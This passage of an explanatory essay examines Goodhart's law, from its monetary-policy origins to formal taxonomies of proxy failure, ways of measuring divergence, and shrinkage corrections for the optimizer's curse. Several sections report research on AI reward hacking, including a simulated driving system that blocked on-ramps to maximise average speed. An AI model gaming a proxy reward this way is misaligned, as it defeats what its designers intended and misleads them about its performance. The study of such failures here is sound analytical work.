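# Measuring how far proxies diverge from goals: can Goodhart's law be made operational?

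## What is Goodhart's law, and in what four ways can a proxy fail?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it for control. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former monetary adviser at the Bank of England, and people now apply it to exam results, hospital targets, bonus schemes and the training of AI systems. In each case, the goal is what the person or body choosing the measure wants more of, and the proxy is the measured quantity that stands in for it. Stated this generally, the law is hard to dispute but also hard to use, because it doesn't specify how far a proxy will diverge from its goal, or in what way.

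### What broke in the 1970s

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. They could not set inflation directly, but past data showed a fairly steady relation between the quantity of money and national income in cash terms, so a bank might hope to control prices by controlling the money supply. Each country tended to pick whichever definition of money had the steadiest relation to income, as Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018). By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the definitions that the authorities had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account it was a throwaway line, and it rested on limited evidence.

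Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates, and one of these economists judged the equations good enough to guide policy. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche tested equations of this kind by fitting them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and forecasting the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of them the miss was more than twice the equation's standard error of about 1%. For M1, the narrow measure, only two misses were that large.

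Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that until 1971 a cartel of the big banks fixed the interest rates on both loans and deposits. The gap between the two rates therefore stayed constant throughout the data, so no equation could capture its effect. A reform in September 1971 ended the cartel and the ceilings on lending. Banks then bid against one another for deposits, and the gap narrowed. At times it turned negative, so firms could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. This inflated M3 with funds that had little bearing on the real economy.

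M3 grew faster than forecast because the authorities had changed the rules of banking, which would have happened without anyone gaming a target. The episode therefore supports a narrower claim than the proverbial form of Goodhart's law. Comparisons across countries give better evidence that targeting itself matters. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites 1985 work by Andersen that found the targeted aggregate in each country had a different relation to the economy from the untargeted ones.

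### Campbell's law and Strathern's wording

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law from different material, arguably before Goodhart. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's illustrations was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed, which improved the clearance rate but made justice worse.

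The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, not monetary policy. She took the idea from Hoskin (1996), whose *The 'awful idea of accountability'* had already turned Goodhart's remark into a general law about measures that become targets.

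Testing these statements would require measuring different things, although people treat them as one law. Goodhart's remark is about a relation between two variables, and a run of bad forecasts is evidence for it. Under Campbell's law, more use of an indicator brings more corruption of the indicator and more harm to the underlying process, and the indicator alone can't reveal that harm. Strathern's sentence is about how much we can still learn from a measure. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one, and this could happen even if every student had learned more.

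Goodhart's remark also overlaps with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes. *Goodhart's law* adds that the authorities, having announced a target, want to be seen to hit it and may overlook manipulation that helps them.

### States, goals and cut-offs

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in the online essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four separate mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave each a small formal model.

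A system can be in any of a set of states, s. The goal G gives each state a number for its true worth to whoever is in charge, whom the paper calls the "regulator". The proxy M gives each state a number that the regulator can see. The regulator keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c, and raising the cut-off c is the simplest way to increase the optimisation pressure. If M and G are on the same scale, the difference between them is the discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ, and the size of ξ is the obvious measure of divergence. If they are on different scales, we can only track the statistical relationship between them. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of that relationship caused by optimisation.

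Suppose a school wants to fill an advanced mathematics class. G is how much mathematics a pupil knows, M is the pupil's score on an entrance test, and c is the pass mark.

The school can use the score to select pupils, by admitting those above c, or it can intervene by coaching the pupils, rewriting the syllabus or altering the marks. Selection leaves the process that produced the scores unchanged, while intervention alters it and can change what a given score means. Regressional and extremal failure can both arise from selection alone, but causal failure can't. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests recognising causal failure by checking whether the problem disappears when one merely picks states that already have a high proxy value, instead of bringing such states about.

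### Regressional and extremal failure

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy measures its goal inexactly, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the effects. The model is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A pupil who scores 95 probably knows a lot and probably also had some luck with the questions, so the school should expect the pupil's knowledge to fall somewhat short of the score. This effect is also the most benign, because choosing the top scorers is still the school's best strategy, and its only error is to overestimate their knowledge. It can correct that error by admitting pupils on one test and estimating their knowledge from a second test whose errors are independent of the first's.

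Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In one form, which the paper calls model insufficiency, the proxy simplifies the goal in a way that was harmless in the range where people checked it. The model is M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is the error from this simplification (not a derivative), so ξ now depends on the state and is no longer a random draw. Suppose the school once compared its test with long oral examinations of ordinary pupils and found a good match. Writing speed barely affects those pupils' scores, but it explains nearly all the differences among the strongest pupils in the country, who can all do every question, so a school that admits the top ten will select mainly for speed.

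In the other form, a change of regime, the relation itself changes at some boundary a, so that G = M + x when M is at or below a and G = M + y when M is above it. An instrument that measures wind speed, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. In the school example, pupils who score above a might move on to a harder paper, where a faulty conversion table credits each of them with five marks too many. Score and knowledge would then agree up to a, but above it G = M − 5.

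This toy model shows a milder failure than the text around it describes. Knowledge still rises mark for mark with the score on both sides of the boundary, so the ranking goes wrong only within five marks of a, and a school with a pass mark well above that admits exactly the right pupils. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example of a more severe failure. It draws points at random from a bell-shaped cloud in which score and knowledge correlate, allows only points inside a large circle, and picks the highest score out of k draws. As k grows, the winner's knowledge at first rises along with the score. With enough draws, though, the winner lies at the point on the circle's edge where the score is highest, and knowledge there is only average. The correlation in the cloud hasn't changed, but the boundary now determines which point wins.

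### Causal failure

Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by where the intervention lands.

An intervention may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. In the paper's example, the results of two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better than others at taking tests. If a teacher trains that general skill, the correlation is likely to fall, since it now has to come from other factors. In the simplest version, each result is the shared skill X plus an independent error, all with equal variance. The correlation is then 0.5 before the training and zero once every pupil has the same X. Yet the pupils may be doing better on both tests, so a fall in correlation is a poor measure of harm. The fall still counts as a Goodhart effect under the paper's definition, though the paper acknowledges that the outcome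 need not be worse.

The intervention may instead act on an intermediary X, through which the goal affects the proxy. For example, understanding mathematics leads pupils to write out the standard steps of a solution, which earn marks. If the teacher drills the steps until everyone can recite them, scores rise but no longer show how well pupils understand mathematics, and their understanding may not have changed at all.

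In the crudest case, the teacher manipulates the metric by writing in higher marks. Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that this example assumes the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is instead someone the regulator is trying to manage, the same act falls into a different category.

### Adversarial failure

That heading is adversarial Goodhart, where other agents with their own aims respond to the proxy. In the variant the paper calls adversarial misalignment, the regulator offers no incentive. The regulator's proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is unrelated to that goal. An agent who knows this selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal.

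Suppose a ministry will expand the schools with the best scores, and a tutoring company cares only about fees. Before the ministry chooses, the company concentrates on schools where good fees coincide with a large X, the part of a score that comes from drill rather than learning. If X averages zero, then across all schools the company's goal (fees, G_A) has no correlation with the measure it uses to choose schools (M_A). But X is mostly positive among the schools that pass the ministry's cut-off, so the ministry's selection creates a correlation that helps the company.

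A cobra effect starts when a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a proxy. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Formally, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the proxy, M_R. In the normal cobra effect, the agent then finds and manipulates Y, a cause of the proxy that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. For a school test, Y might be advance knowledge of the questions. In a US experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught struggling children for fees that depended on the children's test gains, and an outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test.

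In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent also responds to an incentive, but only by selecting. A school on a bonus scheme might enter its strongest pupils for the test and keep the rest at home. Each pupil's score still means what it did before, but the school's average now describes only its strongest pupils.

### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to Garrabrant's essay, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. If a proxy is imperfect but none of the other three mechanisms is at work, it remains as good a measure as it was before, however hard one selects on it. The reply would reserve the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the proxy's original error.

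The objection seems right about Goodhart's words, and Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed. It is less clearly right about his evidence. Central banks had chosen the aggregates with the steadiest records, and the best of several noisy records should be expected to look worse afterwards, so some of the disappointment with the chosen aggregates could be regressional. The narrower definition also makes measurement awkward, because one has to estimate the ordinary error before subtracting it. The reply mentions in passing that this is a trap, because the correlation between two variables usually falls when one looks only at the top of the range, even if the relation between them is intact.

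The same reply's author considers "adversarial" too broad, and would separate, for instance, a reward whose highest point is in the wrong place from one that gives bad incentives only locally, such as a tax schedule that punishes people for earning slightly more. Another possible category is corrupted information, where an agent finds it easier to deceive than to perform. The author adds that regressional and extremal failure are defined statistically while adversarial failure is defined in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything, but had largely accepted this. Manheim answered in the comments that the paper already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others, and that later work had led him to think that every failure among several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or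 poor coordination.

If Manheim is right, "adversarial" describes who broke the link between proxy and goal, while the other three names describe how it broke, so one event can fit more than one category. The British money supply, the law's founding case, fits three of the four. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls adversarial failure the primary mechanism behind the original law, and the firms that borrowed in order to deposit were agents with aims of their own. But the failure also looks like a change of regime, because the gap between loan and deposit rates had never moved before and then did. It looks causal too, because the authorities' own reform set the gap moving.

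Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram that links an intervention, a target and a measure. The mistake can be about the structure (which variables affect which), the function (how strongly, and in what shape) or the randomness (how the chance components are distributed). The typology separately classifies why the belief was wrong. It may have been false when someone learned it, it may have gone out of date, or the intervention itself may have made it false. Causal Goodhart becomes an error of structure and extremal Goodhart an error of function, while adversarial Goodhart is a case of the world having changed since one learned about it. This scheme is tidier and separates how a belief is wrong from why, but it handles regressional failure less well. Mateusz has to treat regressional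 failure as an intervention that affects the measure directly as well as through the target, whereas the school that admits lucky pupils has not intervened on anything.

### From mechanisms to numbers

Neither scheme is applied to data. Suppose the head of the school finds that, over five years, the correlation between entrance score and later marks among admitted pupils has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3. A higher pass mark could cause that drop by narrowing the range of scores. So could a test that rewards speed at the top, a year of coaching, or a leaked exam paper. The models include no test to distinguish these causes, and no estimator for the variance of the noise, the boundary a, or an X that the school never observes. The paper even gives the same equation for both kinds of cobra effect. The first and simplest model, M = G + noise, has a more basic gap. It assumes that one can subtract knowledge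 from marks, but nobody has specified how much mathematical knowledge a mark represents.

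## What must be specified before divergence becomes a number?

The head of the school needs a way to convert between knowledge and marks before subtracting one from the other, but that alone is not enough. Measuring divergence requires five things: a goal, or a stand-in that people accept for it; a scale for the goal; a population of cases; a measure of optimisation pressure; and a baseline to compare the outcome with. The same proxy can look harmful or harmless depending on what someone chooses for each.

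### The goal and its scale

Researchers can rarely observe the goal itself, so they usually compare the proxy with a better measure that is harder to obtain. The school, for example, could use a long oral examination. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score on the reward its designers specified but does badly at what they wanted. In their language-model experiment, they used a large model of human preferences as the goal and a smaller one as the proxy. They didn't train anything directly on the large model because they had found that a system could hack it too. Their result for language models therefore measures the gap between the two preference models and leaves out any error that both share.

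Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, rejects the attempt to measure divergence, arguing that abstract goals have too many meanings for any concrete measure to translate them, and that it is therefore a mistake to class proxies as successes or failures at all. The objection is strongest where people dispute the goal, as they often do with the purpose of a law. It is weaker where they agree on a stand-in, since two doctors can disagree about what health is and still both count deaths.

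Even an agreed goal needs a scale. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI models for legal reasoning, sets one in its "regret gap", which is the rise in the proxy since training began, minus α times the rise in the true reward. The constant α converts gains in the true reward into units of the proxy. The paper estimates α from the first tenth of training, assuming that the proxy and the true reward rise in proportion during that time. If α is 2, and the proxy has risen by 10 and the true reward by 4, the gap is 2. But if the model games the proxy from the first step, so that half of the proxy's early rise reflects no progress toward the goal, the estimated α will be twice what it should be, and the gap will stay at zero for as long as the gaming continues at the same rate. The paper also tracks the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window, which needs no conversion but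 doesn't show whether the true reward went up or down.

### Which cases, and how hard a push

The correlation between a proxy and a goal depends on the population as well as the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, specify the population as a probability distribution over all the options. If the discrepancy ξ between proxy and goal is independent of the goal, the correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of the goal. Suppose the errors in a mathematics test have a standard deviation of 5 marks. The correlation between scores and knowledge is 0.89 in a town where pupils' knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 marks, but 0.71 in a town where that standard deviation is 5, even though the test is equally accurate in both.

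Laidlaw and colleagues tie the definition of a proxy to a population for a related reason. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the goal across the situations that arise under some "base policy", meaning the ordinary behaviour the designers had in mind. Without that requirement, the goal with its sign reversed would count as a hacked proxy, though it was never a reasonable proxy. In one of their simulations, an AI system controls a few cars among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which go together when people drive normally. But when the system maximised average speed, it learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it stood still. This is one reason why a correlation observed before anyone targets a measure is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

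A claim about how common Goodhart effects are must also specify the population of cases it covers. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in many small artificial environments where a program learns to collect a numerical reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy harder eventually reduced performance on the goal. That percentage depends on the environments and pairs of rewards sampled, so it isn't a base rate for hospitals or chatbots.

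Optimisation pressure has no common unit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the share of options that survive selection, so keeping the top 1% is more pressure than keeping the top 10%. Karwowski and colleagues use a number between 0 and 1 that rises as training leaves less room for random behaviour. Others who train AI systems use the distance from the starting model, and an employer might use the size of a bonus. Nobody knows how to convert a £1,000 bonus into an equivalent cut-off. Since the goal may first rise and then fall as pressure increases, a single figure for divergence means little unless the level of pressure is reported with it. A curve of divergence against pressure is better.

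### Proxies that leave something out

The choice of baseline is easiest to examine in a model where we know everything, including the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that people care about. True utility, which represents the goal, rises with every feature. So does cost, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. Each feature has a minimum value. The proxy rises with some features and omits at least one.

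If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature that the proxy does count, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore can't have maximised the proxy.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. If no feature can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.14. In the simulation, which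 starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

This analysis depends on features competing for resources. If people who try to increase their step count also sleep better as a by-product, the model doesn't apply, because it assumes that sleeping less always frees resources for more steps.

Minimising an omitted feature also isn't always bad. If utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y, then putting the whole budget into y maximises both the proxy and utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which I call compactness after the mathematical property it uses.

 

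Compactness requires that, for every level of utility, the states that are within budget and reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the budget or drops utility below the level. If this condition holds, maximising an incomplete proxy brings utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that the minimum of an omitted feature is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy. The first result doesn't establish how much utility is lost when an omitted feature declines, whereas with compactness that loss can be made arbitrarily large. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar theorem for AI agents, which put too little effort into whatever their evaluation doesn't cover.

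### Neth's two replacements

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) argues that compactness is the wrong condition and gives a simple example. It has two non-negative features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Utility is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. Utility is highest when x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which gives a total of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy pushes y down to 0. Since 2^0 is 1, that leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and utility are both about 4.25.

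Compactness holds in this example but is too weak to settle whether the proxy does harm. A world that starts at (3, 3) falls from 6 to 4.25, while one that starts at (2, 2) improves from 4 to 4.25. The guarantee applies only when the minimum of y is low enough, and here y can't go below zero.

The compactness condition is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower bound. If we pick a level below that bound, every affordable state has at least that much utility, and the affordable states extend downwards without limit. Neth shows this by applying the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which keeps utility between 0 and 1. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to the corner, so the same failure occurs even though compactness no longer holds.

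Neth offers two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the optimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then always ends in a worse state than the one it began from.

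In the example, Minimal Balance holds for every starting state. Actual Balance holds starting from (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails starting from (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. If we already know that the omitted features will hit their minimums, "that would be worse than now" leads in one step to "we will end up worse off than now". Still, it replaces a question about topology with one that people can argue about using evidence, which is whether we fail to measure something whose complete loss no gain in the measured features could make up for. A university department that counts publications can ask this about the significance of its papers. The condition is weaker in considering only complete loss. The results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth acknowledges that they imply nothing about how quickly it gets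 there. Most real institutions stop, or change the measure, long before an omitted feature reaches its minimum.

### Loss compared with what?

Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible utility minus the utility where the proxy is highest. In the example it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, regardless of the starting state. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility where the proxy is highest. It is about 1.75 when the world starts at (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, when it starts at (2, 2).

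The two losses serve different decisions. Ideal loss is the most it would be worth giving up to discover the true goal and maximise that instead, if the sacrifice is measured in the same units. Actual loss shows whether it is better to maximise the proxy or leave things alone. From (2, 2), someone who can't measure beauty would do better to maximise happiness than to leave things alone.

Karwowski and colleagues use another baseline, the highest utility reached during optimisation. Suppose the optimiser starts at (2, 2) and raises x, leaving y unchanged, until the budget runs out at (4, 2), where utility is 6. Then y starts to fall, and utility falls with it to 4.25. This run would count as a Goodhart effect because utility ends 1.75 below its peak. Laidlaw and colleagues count reward hacking only when the outcome is worse than the base policy, so if (2, 2) represents the base policy, they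 wouldn't count the same run.

Where a system starts depends on its history. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* points out that people tend to make the easy improvements first, so we should expect many systems to be at a Pareto optimum, where no objective can improve without harm to another. Pushing one objective from there needn't reduce the total straight away. In Neth's example, (2, 4) is a Pareto optimum, and raising x from there lowers y at once, but utility rises from 6 to 6.64 before it falls.

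With any of these baselines, an evaluator attributes every change to the optimisation, which is reasonable in a model but usually wrong outside one. If utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but a recession would have lowered it to 5 anyway, then targeting the proxy lowered it by only 0.75. The right baseline for measuring the effect of targeting is the utility the same system would have had over the same period without the target. Nobody can observe this, so an evaluator has to estimate it, for example from similar places that didn't adopt the target. Neth leaves this attribution problem open.

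### What survives a change of scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how far one can alter the numbers without losing information. Hedden and Nebel (2024) explain in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that only the order matters on an ordinal scale, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the relative sizes of differences also matter, but the unit and zero are arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as mass, only the unit is arbitrary. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes Stevens's rule as using only statistics that stay the same under the allowed transformations.

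By this rule, different statements about a proxy need different amounts of structure in the goal:

- "The proxy misses the optimum" requires only that we can identify the best states. Minimal Balance survives any rescaling that leaves those states the best, even if it scrambles the order of all the others.
- "Things got worse" requires an order. Actual Balance survives any rescaling that preserves it.
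- "We lost this much" requires an interval scale and a stated unit.

Neth's squeezed utility function preserves the order of states, so maximising the proxy still misses the optimum, does harm when starting from (3, 3) and helps when starting from (2, 2). But ideal loss shrinks from 2.40 to 0.0128, and actual loss from (3, 3) shrinks from 1.75 to 0.0116. The ratio of actual to ideal loss also changes, from 0.73 to 0.91, so neither the losses nor their ratio is meaningful if the goal is merely ordinal.

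Expressing a loss as a percentage of the goal also requires a true zero. A fall from 6 to 4.25 is a loss of 29%, but adding 100 to every utility, which an interval scale allows, makes it a loss of under 2%. A claim that a target destroyed a third of a school's educational value therefore assumes that educational value has a true zero.

Whether an average rises or falls can also depend on how ordered answers are scored. Suppose two patients both rate their health as "fair", and after a hospital adopts a target, one says "good" and the other "poor". If "poor", "fair" and "good" score 1, 2 and 3, the average hasn't changed. If "good" scores 5 instead, the average has risen, and if "poor" scores −5 instead, it has fallen. All three scorings preserve the order. Bond and Lang (2019) make this argument about happiness surveys in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. They find, for example, that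 the Easterlin paradox, in which countries grow richer without growing happier, depends on whether happiness follows a normal or a log-normal distribution. In response, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* presents a test for whether any relabelling of the answers could reverse a given regression result. Where none could, it treats the remaining possible reversals as speculative. Averages can still be useful when a goal is ordinal, but anyone who reports that a target lowered average satisfaction should check whether another scoring would reverse the finding.

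Neth's example adds happiness to beauty, which also assumes that the trade-off between them is settled. Hedden and Nebel consider the harder case in which the components of a goal have different types of scale. One can discard information from the richer scales or add arbitrary structure to the poorer ones, but neither option is attractive. They argue that an overall comparison is still possible but don't offer a general method for making one.

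### Comparing one domain with another

A raw loss is in the units of its goal, so we can't use it to compare a proxy's failure in traffic with one in medicine. A ratio of two losses, or of a loss to a possible gain, has no units. If the goal is measured on an interval scale, the ratio also doesn't depend on where zero is set. For four simulated tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues report the median true reward under the base policy, after maximising the proxy, and after training on the true reward, which is enough to calculate both ratios. The last column below divides the loss relative to the base policy by the gain from training on the true reward.

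| Task | Base policy | Proxy maximised | Trained on true reward | Raw loss | Loss ÷ possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | 526,400 | 18.0 |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | 55,100 | 40.8 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 1.8 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 1.3 |

Glucose control is almost ten times worse than traffic when measured by raw loss, but traffic is more than twice as bad when measured by the ratio. The raw-loss comparison is meaningless because recording commuting time in smaller units would reverse it.

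The ratio's denominator should be the best attainable result, but training on the true reward only approximates that. In the tomato task, one of the methods for restraining the proxy reached 9.17, more than training on the true reward did, so the ratio there is at most about 1.06. The ratio also becomes very large when the base policy is already close to the best, which partly explains the traffic figure.

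Other denominators are possible. In their own theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, while Karwowski and colleagues rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. On that scale no loss can exceed 1, but a large loss will look small if the worst policy is catastrophic. Whichever denominator is used, a pandemic is no less important than a traffic jam, even though its ratio in the table is much lower.

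## How much does the goal lag when we select on the proxy?

A school that merely selects pupils by test score can still run into regressional error, because some high scores are partly luck, and extremal failure, because the test may work differently at the top of the range. In both cases, a natural measure of divergence is the lag, which is the selected pupils' proxy score minus their average goal value on the same scale. For regressional error, the lag has an exact formula if the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed.

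### The normal case

We measure everything from the average, so a score of 10 means 10 marks above the average pupil. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. G has variance a, ξ has variance b, and their covariance is c, which is positive if pupils who know more also tend to get more undeserved marks.

When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is their covariance divided by the variance of the one we observe. The covariance of G with M is a + c, because M contains G itself (which contributes a) and ξ (which contributes c). The variance of M is a + b + 2c. So a pupil with score m has an expected goal of

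m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and a score of 10, the expected goal is 10 × 4/5 = 8 if c = 0, and 10 × 5/7, or about 7.1, if c = 1. If c = −1, it is 10 × 3/3 = 10, and there is no lag, because the test under-marks strong pupils by just enough to cancel their luck. If c is below −1, the expected goal exceeds the score.

Statisticians call the usual fall from 10 to 8 regression to the mean. They correct for it by multiplying the score by a/(a + b), which they call shrinkage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient for everyone above a high cut-off. It also proves that the correlation between score and goal among those people falls to zero as the cut-off rises, whatever the value of c. In the example with c = 0, the correlation is 0.89 across all pupils but only about 0.37 among those who score above 10. Yet these pupils'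 knowledge averages 8.4 marks above the mean, so the strict cut-off has not harmed the school's selection.

The formula requires a, b and c, but the school observes only the variance of the scores. A second test helps. If the errors on the two tests are independent of each other and of knowledge, the scores share only knowledge, and their covariance is a. In the example, the two scores would correlate at 0.8, which equals the shrinkage factor.

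A retest can reveal random error but not systematic error. Suppose half the variance of b comes from writing speed, which helps the same pupils on both tests. The correlation between the tests rises to 4.5/5 = 0.9, so the school predicts a goal of 9 for a pupil who scored 10, when the correct prediction is still 8. If all of b repeated on the retest, the correlation would be 1 and the school would detect no lag.

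### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens to anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Suppose three projects are all truly worth zero, and each is estimated with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85, even though each estimate was unbiased before the choice. With a thousand such projects, the expected disappointment would be about 3.2.

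This is the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper on decision analysis. The disappointment shrinks slowly as the real differences between options grow. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures in their original paper that had made the disappointment look much smaller. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported.

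The top scorer is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally noisy. If some are noisier than others, shrinking the estimates can change their order. Let a = 4 again. A pupil who scores 12 on a short test with b = 4 has an expected goal of 6, while a pupil who scores 10 on a longer test with b = 1 has an expected goal of 8. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia article about AI alignment, has a more extreme example. Five options are each worth $10, with estimates off by about $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates off by about $100. A losing option will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

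Overestimating the winner is a different loss from failing to choose the best option. Suppose a company tests several designs and picks the one with the highest estimated value, 10. Its true value is 8, while the best design's is 9. The company overestimated its winner by 2 but lost only 1 by choosing it. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the second loss regret, and it is the same quantity as Neth's ideal proxy loss. They show that regret equals the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true value (10 − 8 = 2) minus the amount by which that estimate exceeds the best design's true value (10 − 9 = 1).

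### Correcting the winners of online experiments

Large internet companies are well placed to correct for the curse because they run thousands of A/B tests, experiments that show a new version of a product to randomly chosen users. A company can use its past tests to estimate how much true effects vary, then shrink each new estimate accordingly. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes.

One version doesn't even require an explicit estimate of how the true effects are distributed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe a result called Tweedie's formula. If the error is normal, independent of the goal and of known variance b, then the expected goal at score m is

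m + b × (the slope of log f at m),

where f is the density of the observed scores. If scores are thinning out quickly at m, the slope is steeply negative and the correction is large. In the school example with c = 0, the slope at a score of 10 is −2, which gives 10 − 2 = 8, as before.

The formula matters because true effects are often not normal. Azevedo and colleagues report that most changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine did very little, while a few did a great deal. A small estimated gain is therefore probably luck and should shrink almost to zero, while a huge one is probably real and needs little correction. The correction also affects which changes a firm should launch. With an error typical of a Bing experiment, a firm that can launch changes for free should launch any change whose estimated gain is above 0.47 standard errors. If a launch costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality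 is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested such corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had rerun on fresh samples, using the first result of each to predict the second. Shrinking every estimate by the same rule reduced the average prediction error by 12% compared with no correction, and a method that shrinks large effects less reduced it by 21%. Some of the remaining error must come from noise in the reruns. This is good evidence that shrinkage corrects for random error, but a rerun measures the same metric again, so it can't show whether the metric was worth raising.

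No single correction suits every purpose. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the raw estimates were best for deciding which option to pick. They were also best for predicting how the winner would perform when the options differed a lot. When the options were close together, picking the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on another gave better predictions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that the bias persists across any number of experiments if each one is small. Arbital adds that shrinkage depends on an assumed distribution of true values, and a wide enough search will tend to find the places where that assumption is wrong.

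### Why the tails decide

In the normal case, the goal lags behind the proxy but keeps rising with it. That can change when large errors are more common than large values of the goal.

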